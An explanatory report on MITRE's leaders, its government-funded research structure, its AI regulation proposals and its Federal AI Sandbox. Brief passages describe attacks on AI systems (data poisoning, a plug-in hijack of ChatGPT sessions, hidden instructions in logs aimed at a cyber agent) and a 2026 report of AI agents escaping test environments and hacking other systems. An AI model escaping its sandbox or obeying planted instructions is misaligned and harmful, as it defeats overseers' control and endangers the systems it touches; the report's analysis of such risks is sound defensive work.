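# Mark Peters, Charles Clancy and MITRE's AI strategy

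## MITRE, its two leaders and who decides its AI work

MITRE is a private, not-for-profit company that does research and engineering for the US government. According to *Mark Peters named MITRE president and CEO* (Nuclear News, 2024), the Air Force sponsored its creation in 1958 to design an early Cold War air-defense system. MITRE now has close to 10,000 staff and works on air traffic control, tax administration, health care and weapons, among other areas. Cybersecurity specialists know it best for ATT&CK, a public catalog of the techniques that hackers use. A related catalog, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

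Mark Peters has been MITRE's chief executive since September 2024, and Charles Clancy has been its chief technology officer since October 2023. Both speak publicly about how to protect AI from attack, how to test it before the government relies on it, and how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI. Acting on those views is harder because government agencies choose and pay for nearly all of MITRE's work.

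### Six centers and their sponsors

MITRE's main business is running six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A government agency, called the sponsor, pays for an FFRDC, and an outside organization runs it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, the sponsor monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use. The center has to meet a long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well.

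The center sees government data and other companies' proprietary data that a normal contractor would not. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. According to MITRE's *R&D Centers*, FFRDCs also cannot by law manufacture products or compete directly with industry. The Federal Acquisition Regulation words the ban on competition more narrowly. It says an FFRDC may not bid against ordinary firms when an agency invites proposals, unless the contract is to run an FFRDC. So MITRE can build an AI prototype, license it to a company or help an agency judge vendors' bids, but it cannot be the vendor itself.

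The table lists each center's sponsor and the value of MITRE's work for that agency in 2025. The amounts come from ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398758* (2026), a copy of MITRE's federal audit record.

| Center | Sponsor | MITRE's work for the agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense (now also "Department of War") | $1.30 billion |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | $174 million |
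| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs and others as co-sponsors | $125 million (Internal Revenue Service), $67 million (Veterans Affairs) |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | $144 million |
| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services | $188 million |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $30 million |

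These amounts cover all of MITRE's work for an agency, so they may not match a center's budget. Classified customers accounted for another $197 million. The Defense Department accounted for 57 percent of the $2.27 billion total, so it is the customer most likely to shape MITRE's AI work.

Sponsors also decide whether a center continues, through a process described in MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025). A sponsoring agreement typically runs for five years. During that time, the agency issues contracts and tasks, usually under a ceiling on staff-years that Congress requires. Before renewal, the agency must review the center's quality, objectivity and cost, and the agency head then decides. An agency that still wants the center but is unhappy with MITRE can hold a competition for a new operator. MITRE's cuts and staff losses in 2025 came in addition to these routine controls.

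### From Providakes to Peters

Jason Providakes became chief executive in 2017 and retired in 2024, after 37 years at the company. During his tenure, MITRE set up several of the bodies it uses for work its sponsors have not ordered, and Peters took them over. MITRE's *Jason Providakes, Ph.D.* credits him with MITRE Labs, a division of more than 4,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, and with MITRE Engenuity, a subsidiary that works with private companies. He also oversaw the start of the Center for Data-Driven Policy, which helps government and think tanks assess what a policy would do.

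MITRE (2024) announced on June 27 that Peters would take over on September 3. He trained as a geologist and geophysicist and specializes in the nuclear fuel cycle and nuclear waste. He held leadership posts at Los Alamos and Argonne, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and then directed a third, Idaho National Laboratory. He next became executive vice president for laboratory management at Battelle, a research organization that helps run eight FFRDCs. He also chaired the council that represents the directors of the department's 17 laboratories.

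None of that experience is in AI. The announcement and Nextgov's *Mitre hires Battelle vet as chief executive* mention AI only in lists of the fields MITRE works in. Peters did have experience working under a sponsor, since most of the national laboratories are FFRDCs too. He arrived without a public agenda. "I have ideas," he told MITRE for a staff profile, adding that he wanted to hear from people first.

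### Clancy's route to chief technology officer

Clancy is an engineer and computer scientist, but AI is not his main field either. He started at the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and worked there mainly on wireless communications. He then became a professor of cybersecurity at Virginia Tech and ran its Hume Center, which does defense and intelligence research. He also co-founded five defense-technology start-ups. In *MITRE on National S&T Strategy*, an interview from about early 2024, he told Jordan Schneider that his expertise was in telecommunications, wireless and cyber, and that he relied on MITRE's specialists for other subjects.

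Clancy joined MITRE in 2019 as vice president for intelligence programs. In 2020 the company set up MITRE Labs, moved nearly half its workforce there and made Clancy the general manager and "chief futurist" (MITRE, 2020). Jay Schnitzer, a physician, had been chief technology officer for eight years when MITRE gave the post to Clancy in October 2023 (MITRE, 2023). Clancy continued to run MITRE Labs and also took over the company's independent research program.

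His title has since changed. MITRE's *Discovery, Innovation, and Solutions* (2025), an overview dated December 10, still listed him as general manager of MITRE Labs, and a MITRE post from around March 2026 still called him senior vice president of MITRE Labs. A later list of executives in MITRE's *Our Board of Trustees* gives his title as senior vice president for technology and engineering, and chief technology officer.

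MITRE does not seem to have explained the switch in public, but changes to the organization beneath Clancy offer a clue. MITRE's *Douglas Robbins* describes Robbins as the vice president leading the Labs' innovation centers, but he now heads a Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital. On August 6, MITRE put Glenn Daly in charge of a new Center for Engineering and Analysis, whose fields include systems engineering, modeling and emerging technologies, all of which the Labs used to cover (MITRE, 2026). It looks as though MITRE split the Labs into a few larger centers and left Clancy in charge of the technical staff under a broader title.

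### What the two men control

If the Internal Revenue Service wanted help using AI to select tax returns for audit, it would write a task under its sponsoring agreement. Public Sector, one of MITRE's two mission divisions, led by Beth Meinert, would take the job. The other, National Security, led by Keoki Jackson, would do so for a military customer. Clancy's side would supply engineers. He described this to Schneider as a matrix in which half the company is grouped by technology, much like university departments, the other half is grouped by agency, and each project draws about equally on both.

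The accounts fit that description. MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists spending of $1.24 billion for National Security, $827 million for Public Sector and only $77 million for MITRE Labs, the division that began with nearly half the workforce. The Labs figure is probably so low because its engineers charged most of their hours to sponsors' projects. The agency chooses the AI problem, and Clancy has a large say in who works on it and with what tools.

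His current duties, as MITRE's *Charles Clancy, Ph.D.* lists them, include technology strategy, independent research, laboratory infrastructure, partnerships with industry and universities, and research consortia. MITRE's *Brian Abrahamson* assigns corporate strategy, government relations and communications to the chief operating officer. Peters is above both men and, according to MITRE's *Mark Peters, Ph.D.*, oversees every field the company works in. He can set priorities and reorganize, but he answers to a board of trustees and cannot make an agency order AI work that it does not want.

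MITRE's leaders have the most freedom in independent research and development (IR&D), which is research that MITRE chooses for itself. MITRE's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report IR&D costs of $112.6 million in 2024 and $110.1 million in 2023. The 2024 figure is about 4.6 percent of that year's revenue of $2.47 billion.

MITRE chooses the topics of its independent research and development (IR&D), but the government still pays for most of it indirectly. MITRE books IR&D as a general and administrative cost, which makes it part of overhead. About 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from cost-reimbursable contracts, under which the customer pays the direct cost of a project plus a share of overhead. An agency may therefore pay part of the cost of an AI experiment it never asked for. MITRE negotiates its billing rates with a government contracting office, and Defense Department auditors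 can challenge what goes into them, so the government has some control over the size of the IR&D budget.

The accounts give only a single total for the program, so the share spent on AI is unclear. MITRE's *Independent Research* describes "doubling down on AI expertise" and names cybersecurity, fraud detection and military command and control as uses. Yet the long-term bets that MITRE calls moonshots are in cancer, quantum computing and synthetic biology. AI was also only one of ten strategic focus areas at MITRE Labs in late 2025, and it competes with other research for the program's money.

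Control over equipment is another way to influence MITRE's AI work. MITRE spent $90 million on property and equipment of all kinds in 2024, up from $66 million in 2023. Its best-known AI hardware is the Federal AI Sandbox, a supercomputer that MITRE's sponsors share. It is hard to tell who runs the sandbox within MITRE. Clancy is responsible for laboratory infrastructure and Abrahamson for "mission computing", but Meinert was the executive who spoke for the sandbox in MITRE's *April 2026* newsletter.

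That leaves policy papers and public statements, which cost little, need no task order and are fairly new for MITRE. Schneider recalled hearing that, five years before the interview, the company had a communications person whose job was to say "no comment". Clancy explained that sponsors used to treat MITRE as an insular adviser with no opinions of its own, and that many now want it to be more vocal, partly so that investors and start-ups learn what the government needs. His second reason was that no single agency is the right audience for MITRE's thoughts on semiconductors, for example, so the company has to address the White House, Congress and everyone else at once. The same applies to AI, because an agency can order help with its own office software or weapons, but the question of how the country should invest in AI spans departments.

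MITRE reported no lobbying in its 2024 tax return, so officially these papers are technical advice. Clancy's explanation that the company speaks up because its sponsors want it to also suggests a limit on what it will say. MITRE depends on those agencies to renew its contracts, so it has good reason not to attack their policies, and its leaders will probably favor proposals that a sponsor could adopt.

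### AI assurance, and how to test a claims-sorting tool

MITRE often uses the term "AI assurance", by which it means work throughout a system's life that gives justified confidence that the system functions with acceptable risk. Confidence is justified when someone can produce the evidence for it. How much risk is acceptable depends on the use. A mistake in a disability claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent, which is far more serious than a bad film recommendation. Security is only part of assurance. In its December 2025 overview, MITRE listed both using ATLAS to identify threats and developing new standards and best practices under AI assurance.

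The evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which government engineers usually use as a single phrase. For example, an AI tool might sort benefit claims into those ready for payment and those that need a caseworker.

Testing means running the tool on, say, 10,000 old claims whose correct answers are known, and recording the results. Suppose it gets 96 percent right. Evaluation means judging that result. The tool may well beat the caseworkers overall, but if most of its 400 errors fall on claims with handwritten medical records, the agency might keep those claims away from it. Verification means checking the tool against written requirements, such as that it logs every decision and never rejects a claim without human review. Validation means checking that it does the job the agency needs in a real office with real claimants.

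A tool can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification required the tool to match past decisions, and past caseworkers wrongly turned away many eligible people, the tool will meet it and keep turning such people away. The checks also have to be repeated, because much of the old evidence no longer applies when Congress changes the eligibility rules or the vendor replaces the underlying model.

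Peters counts all of this among MITRE's "key capabilities". In MITRE's August 2026 newsletter, he argued that independent measurement and testing make it possible for government to adopt AI on a large scale. The FFRDC rules give MITRE a decent claim to independence, since it has no commercial AI model of its own to protect when it tests someone else's. But it does have a stake in how much testing the government orders, because agencies would pay MITRE to do some of it.

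## Clancy's 2023 proposal for regulating AI

Clancy spoke for MITRE on AI security well before he became its chief technology officer. On October 22, 2020, when he ran MITRE Labs, MITRE and Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems. Eleven other organizations helped, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and Cardiff University. The partners renamed the catalog ATLAS the following spring.

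In Microsoft's survey of 28 businesses, 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, according to its *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Security analysts tended to think of attacks on these systems as a future problem. The partners therefore copied the layout of ATT&CK, which those analysts already knew, and began with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had found to work against systems in real use. Microsoft had also learned that attackers combine old methods with new ones. For example, they might use a phishing email to get into a bank's systems, steal its fraud-detection model, and test transactions on the copy until they find some that the original will let through.

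Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI research center, explained most of the technical ideas in MITRE's launch interview, so Clancy looks more like the project's executive backer than its designer. Clancy argued that MITRE should be involved because companies would want a neutral party to collect reports of real attacks and keep the details private. He also said he believed "the risks of AI are often overstated" and recalled a saying in the power industry that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels.

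By the time of the renaming, Clancy was putting more weight on rivalry between countries. He warned that an adversary who steals or reverse-engineers a valuable AI system can replicate it at a fraction of the cost, as Eidson reported in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. Clancy added that the United States could not let other countries take the lead in AI.

MITRE has since added attacks on generative AI to ATLAS, including a 2023 case in which a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plug-in and extract the chat history. In 2024 it started a project with companies such as JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Verizon to expand the catalog. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit that project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and wider coverage of AI agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS every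 month. Using ATLAS is voluntary, but in June 2023 Clancy proposed what the government should require.

### A power grid under the three categories

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) appeared a month after Congress held hearings on how to regulate AI. Clancy was the first of its five authors. Robbins and two others were engineers and scientists at MITRE Labs, and the fifth, Katie Enos, worked in government relations and had been a congressional chief of staff. The paper is a good guide to Clancy's views, but it is also a company document for lawmakers.

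Clancy and colleagues use concepts from security engineering, in which a vulnerability is a weakness, a threat is anything that might exploit it, and risk is the damage that could follow. They sort AI by how people use it: as a component of a larger system, as an aid that augments a person's abilities, or as an agent that pursues a goal independently. They propose that regulation focus on vulnerabilities when AI is a component, on deterring the people who might pose a threat when AI augments their abilities, and on limiting the damage when AI is an agent.

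An electricity company might use an AI component to forecast demand, so that it knows how many power stations to run the next day. An attacker could corrupt the meter readings the component learns from (data poisoning), and the forecast might then fail on the hottest day of the year. Clancy and colleagues would hold the component to the grid's normal software rules and add requirements specific to AI. Each regulated industry would plan how to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, or find an alternative if it judged the framework inadequate.

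They also want regulators to look at how components interact. They argue that accidents in complex software come much more often from parts that work badly together than from one part that breaks. The forecaster and the program that starts the power stations might each pass all their tests, but they could still cause a blackout if the program used yesterday's forecast instead of today's.

Before switching the forecaster on, the company would have to produce an assurance case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system meets stated claims in a given setting. The claim might be that forecasts stay within 3 percent of real demand whenever the temperature is between −10°C and 38°C. The evidence could be results on five years of old data and an exercise in which hired hackers tried to poison the meter readings. The company would then have to argue that this evidence is enough, for instance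 by explaining why the past five years are a guide to next summer. Part of the answer could be an alarm that returns control to a human when the weather leaves the tested range. An assurance case goes further than a model card, a short description of a model's uses and limits, because the company has to convince someone that a claim is true.

It matters a lot who checks the argument, because the company wants to use its system and so has good reason to choose favorable evidence. A regulator without AI engineers may not notice if it does. Clancy and colleagues concede that existing regulators "will all need to beef up their AI expertise", but they do not estimate the cost.

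A criminal who uses a chatbot to find flaws in the company's remote-access software and write convincing emails to its staff is an example of the augmented human. Clancy and colleagues considered this a much more tangible near-term danger than a hostile superintelligence, and thought AI tools for planning cyberattacks could see use in active conflict before the end of 2023. They wanted to punish the criminal rather than restrict augmentation itself, which also helps pathologists find cancer cells. AI systems would need audit trails that document what a user intended and did, penalties would rise with the harm, and the law would distinguish deliberate misuse from "AI accidents". Because prosecution comes after the damage, they would also require providers to let outside watchdogs monitor misuse in close to real time, within privacy limits.

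Audit trails seem less useful for protecting the grid than for fighting ordinary fraud. Many of the hackers a power company fears live in countries that will not extradite them. They can also download a model and run it on their own machines, where no provider keeps a log. Audit trails would work best against people who use commercial services and live where they can be prosecuted.

Finally, someone might give an AI agent a goal and leave it to break into the grid's control network by itself. The 2023 examples were Auto-GPT, a program that used GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out online, and Chaos-GPT, a version with the goal of exterminating humanity. Clancy and colleagues reasoned that an agent would have to use the same openings as a human hacker, though it could work faster and on a larger scale. They recommended that the government strengthen its plans for infrastructure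 where a digital attack could injure people or destroy equipment. They also suggested automated red teaming, in which software plays the attacker, and named MITRE's own tool CALDERA as an example. This approach is useful even if agents never form harmful goals, because human hackers will keep attacking the grid.

To make research on AI agents safe, Clancy and colleagues proposed protected environments with rules like biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. They also asked for more federal money for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They did not say how much, but the money would go first to a common vocabulary and framework for the field. Officials could then check research proposals against alignment principles, much as they check studies on human subjects. A shared vocabulary would help officials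 compare proposals, but it would not make any system safer by itself.

### The dispute with the Future of Life Institute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. Its follow-up in April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), made seven recommendations. Clancy and colleagues quoted all seven as typical of the debate. They saw merit in some of the ideas being debated but thought others would weaken competition or American leadership.

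| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Clancy and colleagues, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits and certification before release | Assurance cases before deployment, preferably under existing industry rules |
| Large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment | Against |
| National AI agencies | Against a single agency; existing regulators should do the work |
| Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Penalties mainly for people who misuse AI |
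| Measures to prevent and track model leaks | No specific recommendation |
| More money for technical safety research | In favor, starting with a vocabulary for alignment |
| Standards for AI-generated content | Research on detecting fakes, plus outside monitoring |

Clancy and colleagues argue against a single regulator because AI will soon be part of most technology. An agency for AI would need to understand medicine, aviation, banking and every other field, and would duplicate the work of regulators who already do. They would instead have the Food and Drug Administration extend its rules for medical software to AI. The Future of Life Institute wanted national agencies to concentrate scarce expertise and avoid a patchwork of rules. The proposed agencies could demand impact assessments from developers and enforce the results.

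MITRE's sector-by-sector approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. An energy regulator can examine a demand forecaster, but no single regulator is clearly responsible for a chatbot that can help with homework, tax returns and attacks on the grid. If each regulator waits until AI enters its own industry, nobody has to check the underlying model before its release. The approach also suits MITRE, which already works for the Federal Aviation Administration and for the department that contains the Food and Drug Administration. These ties do not make the argument wrong, and a new agency would face the same shortage of AI engineers as existing regulators.

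The two sides also disagreed about who should be held responsible when AI causes harm. The institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Clancy and colleagues focused on people with bad intent, but would also hold researchers accountable for unintentionally giving an autonomous system a harmful goal. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially concerning model developers.

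Clancy and colleagues opposed any limit on research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argued that restrictions would also block great benefits and would probably be impractical to apply worldwide.

### Compute limits and runaway agents, three years on

Clancy and colleagues objected to regulating access to computing power, or compute, mainly because new methods were already reducing AI's reliance on it and because a limit that only some countries observed would help America's adversaries. They added that a treaty on AI chips would oblige its members to stop violators by any means, "including kinetic force". The institute's own proposal was weaker. It wanted governments to monitor data centers in their own territory, make suppliers identify their customers, and require a risk assessment before anyone could use large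 amounts of specialized compute.

The evidence for the first objection was thin. Clancy and colleagues cited one paper, on LoRA, a method that makes it cheaper to adapt an already trained model. If part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two narrow ones, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, then adds their product to the original. That means training 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. But somebody still has to pay for the original model, and Clancy and colleagues noted that the cost kept most such work inside big technology companies and well-funded start-ups. The institute had already conceded that better algorithms would cut compute needs, but it still expected the most powerful models to remain too expensive for almost everyone.

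Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published better evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required companies to report training runs above that level. A regulator who looked only at larger runs would have missed most of these models, so Clancy and colleagues were right that a fixed limit becomes outdated.

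Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a lab may need only moderate compute for the final training run but far more for the experiments needed to learn how to train so efficiently. This suggests regulating the research instead of the final run. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose something similar in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log all their computing work and submit to audits. In one of their examples, the share of compute used to make AI more capable falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent serves customers. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

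Another option is to limit what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lab would have to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI's behavior before crossing each limit. It could not get around such a limit by training more efficiently. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later in training, when it practices tasks such as writing code. Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using this measure.

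The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous work might soon fit in an unmonitored cluster. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. All this supports the view that a fixed threshold for training runs is a poor tool. The case for dismissing compute regulation as a whole, as Clancy and colleagues did, is much weaker, though their worry about countries that refuse to join applies to every form of it.

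They also judged that AI acting on its own was less likely to cause harm in the near term than people using AI. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that OpenAI's case exposed deep flaws in the labs' security and in regulation.

The ranking could be correct, since Clancy and colleagues never defined "near term" and people may still do more harm with AI than agents do alone. But the danger they ranked second appeared only about three years later, and it appeared in the laboratory, where their main remedy, hardening infrastructure, helps least. Their proposal for research environments with rules like biosafety levels fits best, but they gave it little more than a sentence.

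### How MITRE's position moved

In July 2024, MITRE published *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*, which offered advice to whoever won that year's presidential election. It cites the 2023 paper and keeps most of its proposals, including the preference for rules by sector, the opposition to limits on AGI research and the request for alignment funding. It is stricter with developers, calling for an executive order to make audit trails mandatory and for developers to disclose their training data and the foundation models they built on.

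In the memo, MITRE also partly addresses the complaint about patchwork rules by proposing a National AI Center of Excellence to share lessons among regulators, improve assurance methods and do applied research. The center would coordinate but not license anything, so there would still be nobody responsible for approving a general-purpose model before release.

After the change of administration, MITRE (2025) advised the White House in March to apply "minimal, targeted rules", though it still supported auditability. Clancy and three of his 2023 co-authors are named on a response from that May, in which MITRE (2025) again advised the government to rely on each sector's existing regulators. MITRE also proposed a network of sector-specific laboratories where government and industry could test AI systems with secure data and realistic simulations. An energy regulator could test the demand forecaster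 there, which would partly address the lack of expertise acknowledged in the 2023 paper.

MITRE therefore kept its preference for existing regulators after a change of president, while other parts of its program became less prominent. In its summary, the May response by Garris, Robbins and colleagues, *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, lists four priorities: ambitious national research projects, federal AI labs, assurance research and the protection of American research from adversaries. The list includes neither alignment nor the disclosure of training data. The White House had asked how research could keep America ahead in AI, which may explain why disclosure rules are missing. This explains the absence of alignment less well, because alignment is a research subject and MITRE had wanted the next president to fund it within a year.

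## The Federal AI Sandbox and AI for cyber defense

MITRE's sponsors already had a shared AI computer, the Federal AI Sandbox, when MITRE proposed shared AI laboratories in May 2025. The Sandbox was Clancy's first large project as chief technology officer, and MITRE (2024) announced it on May 7, 2024, about seven months after he took the post. President Biden's executive order on AI had encouraged agencies to adopt AI, but Clancy argued that they often had nowhere to experiment with it. In Nextgov/FCW's *NVIDIA and MITRE team up on an AI sandbox*, he said the government had plenty of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, but that they were scattered and hard to use for large AI projects.

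MITRE gave the price as $20 million in a 2024 brochure. The original design had 256 GPUs, but MITRE installed 248 NVIDIA H100s in Ashburn, Virginia. The purchase may explain much of the rise in MITRE's equipment spending that year.

An agency gets access through its existing contract with any of MITRE's six centers, without a new purchase. For example, Veterans Affairs could supply old claims for training a small model on the machine. MITRE's engineers would prepare the data, which Clancy called a "white glove service" in IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox*. By March 2026 the sandbox had approval for sensitive but unclassified data, according to MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is enough for most civilian work, but the brochure mentions no approval for secret data, and the Defense Department, MITRE's largest customer,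 has a lot of it.

Clancy's argument for sharing was mostly about cost. The alternative, he told IT Brew, was for every agency to buy its own supercomputer and spend a couple of years working out how to use it. An agency that needs a supercomputer for six weeks a year would leave its own idle for the other 46, while eight such agencies could share one. Clancy's comparison leaves out a third option, which is to rent GPUs from a cloud company for those six weeks. He expected agencies to turn to cloud and AI vendors once they had experimented enough to know what they needed. That suits MITRE, which is not allowed to sell the finished service.

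The arrangement gives NVIDIA an advantage over other vendors, though. The sandbox comes with NVIDIA's full set of AI software, and the company helps run the training workshops. An agency that learns on this equipment will find it easier to buy more of it. The effect may be small because most AI developers already use NVIDIA's chips, but agencies rely on MITRE for neutral advice about what to buy.

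### What 248 processors can train

MITRE rates the sandbox at a peak of 10¹⁸ operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would take 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. Real runs are slower because processors spend part of the time waiting for data. At an assumed 40 percent of the peak, the run would take about 8 years. At that rate, a run one-tenth as large would occupy the whole machine for more than nine months, leaving no time for other agencies.

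The sandbox can easily train small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text (a word or part of one). A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10²² operations. The sandbox could do that in roughly 33 hours at 40 percent utilization, and adapting an existing model would usually take far less time.

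MITRE could train dozens of specialized models a year, but it could not keep up with the largest AI companies. Nextgov/FCW had listed "training frontier models" among the Sandbox's first uses. If that meant general models like those companies', it was unrealistic for a machine this size.

### Weather and benefits

On October 9, 2024, Clancy announced the first three projects at an NVIDIA conference. Each was to produce a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. MeriTalk reported that he wanted MITRE to be able to train such models "from scratch" as well as host models built by others.

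The weather model was meant for forecasting over the oceans. Clancy said forecasts over land were already very good, but that forecasters threw away most of the satellite data on the 71 percent of the planet covered by water. He wanted forecasts as local as a ZIP code, which would help cargo ships and give better warning of extreme weather.

The benefits model was meant to interpret rules that often conflict. For example, Veterans Affairs can rate a veteran as 70 percent disabled, while the Social Security Administration, which has no partial ratings, finds that the same person can still work and pays nothing. MITRE (2024) planned to turn millions of pages of law, regulation and agency policy into tools for the staff who handle such cases. The model would need the same kind of testing as the claims-sorting tool described earlier, because someone could lose their income if it gave a confident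 summary of the wrong rule.

### From one analyst to ten agents

Clancy explained the cyber defense model in the most detail, starting from a shortage of workers. In early 2024 he told Schneider that the United States had about a million cybersecurity jobs and that 35 to 40 percent of them were vacant. By October his estimate was about half a million vacancies.

Schneider objected that employers could fill the jobs by paying more. Clancy replied that higher pay would mostly go to the roughly 600,000 people already in the field, because too few new people were training for it. He had worked on a program to expand the supply of workers in Virginia. The program found that even heavy spending on new faculty and buildings might only double the number of graduates from four-year colleges, which would not close the gap. He concluded that automation was the only effective way to do so.

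His plan began with the security operations center, the team that watches an organization's network for break-ins. MITRE would first record an analyst's daily work and tools. Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in from abroad at 2 a.m. The analyst might check whether the clerk is traveling, look at what the clerk's laptop has sent since the login, and then search for other machines that contacted the same foreign address.

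MITRE would then train a language model to follow this work and recommend the next step, such as checking the laptop's outgoing traffic. Once the model was good enough, MITRE would turn it into an agent that could use the analyst's tools and run the searches itself, so that one person could manage ten agents.

The plan could succeed with much less than a tenfold gain. For 600,000 people to do the work of a million, each would have to do about two-thirds more work. If managing an agent takes a tenth as long as doing the job by hand, agents would need to take over about 44 percent of the work. That is still a large share, because the total includes meetings, repairs and disputes with other departments as well as log searches.

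An AI agent with an analyst's tools also has the analyst's access, which an attacker could try to exploit by hiding instructions in a file name or log entry. MITRE's own ATLAS catalog covers such attacks. It would make sense to let the agent search freely but require a person's approval before it disconnects a machine or deletes an account.

Clancy also thought MITRE would have to build its own model. He told IT Brew that the open models of 2024 could not understand or reason about raw network data, and that MITRE needed "models that speak native cyber". MITRE was asking several agencies for large amounts of data from their networks to train it.

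### China and the 2027 deadline

When he announced the sandbox, Clancy talked about efficiency and the shortage of workers. He had spent much of early 2024 warning about China, which helps explain why he considered the shortage urgent. On February 6 he testified at a House hearing on the security of water systems. MITRE (2024) cited an American intelligence assessment that China was preparing to be ready by 2027 to carry out a sustained, widespread attack on US infrastructure if its leader ordered one.

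Clancy went further after the hearing, saying in Nextgov/FCW's *US must ratchet up its response in pursuing hackers, MITRE CTO argues* that the country had "maybe three years" before China launched an all-out attack on its infrastructure. His remark sounds like a prediction that China would attack, while the intelligence assessment was about what China would be able to do. He was more careful with Schneider, asking what would happen if China invaded Taiwan in three years and wanted to destroy infrastructure instead of just lurking in its networks.

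He thought the cybersecurity industry was unprepared for that case. Its products find and remove intruders, which works fairly well against spies and criminals. But Clancy argued that Russia and China now treat cyberattacks as a strategic weapon, comparable to nuclear weapons in their power to influence other countries, and that vendors have no way to protect a whole nation. He had just met cybersecurity companies in India that knew China was in their country's infrastructure but did not believe it would ever "pull the trigger". A company that doesn't expect an attack has little reason to invest in defenses for a war, so Clancy agreed with Schneider that government would have to lead the research.

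AI was a small part of Clancy's proposals for wartime. He wanted utilities to practice disconnecting the equipment that runs pumps and valves from their office networks, and he wanted the government to attack hackers' systems, as it had just done with Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China. AI analysts would be most useful earlier, when a utility is trying to find out whether hackers are in its network. Many water utilities are too small to employ a security team, and Clancy told IT Brew that AI agents might give small companies cyber analysts for the first time.

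In *Testimony of Dr. Charles Clancy*, Clancy (2024) told another House hearing in July that Chinese state hackers had attacked MITRE earlier that year. MITRE had to report to more than ten federal agencies, each with its own deadline. It needed help from two outside firms and spent weeks tracing the intruder's movements to learn whose data the intruder might have reached. Until then, when many agencies asked if their data was affected, MITRE could only answer "maybe". Clancy used the episode to argue for a single federal office to receive such reports. Faster tracing would also have helped, and he wanted AI agents to do that work.

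### What the sandbox had produced by 2026

MITRE does not appear to have published a measured result for any of the three models. In *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox*, an article for MITRE about an industry award, Manchenton reports that the sandbox trained foundation models and hosted experimental projects in its first year, but gives no figure for how well any of them worked. The March 2026 brochure lists two newer uses, in imagery analysis and the language of aviation, also without results.

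The most detailed account of the sandbox is *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good*, by NVIDIA, the vendor. Its "results" include a 300-fold increase in performance over MITRE's older equipment, which describes only the hardware, and better threat analysis "across 190 nations", which NVIDIA does not explain. The weather project is the most concrete. MITRE and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were combining existing models to develop ocean forecasts for squares 1 kilometer wide, so MITRE seems to have moved away from training this model from scratch.

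A forecast made on a fine grid can still be inaccurate. MITRE could check its forecasts against ocean buoy readings and publish the average error without putting anyone at risk. It has a better reason not to publish how well its cyber model performs, because hackers would like to know which attacks the model misses.

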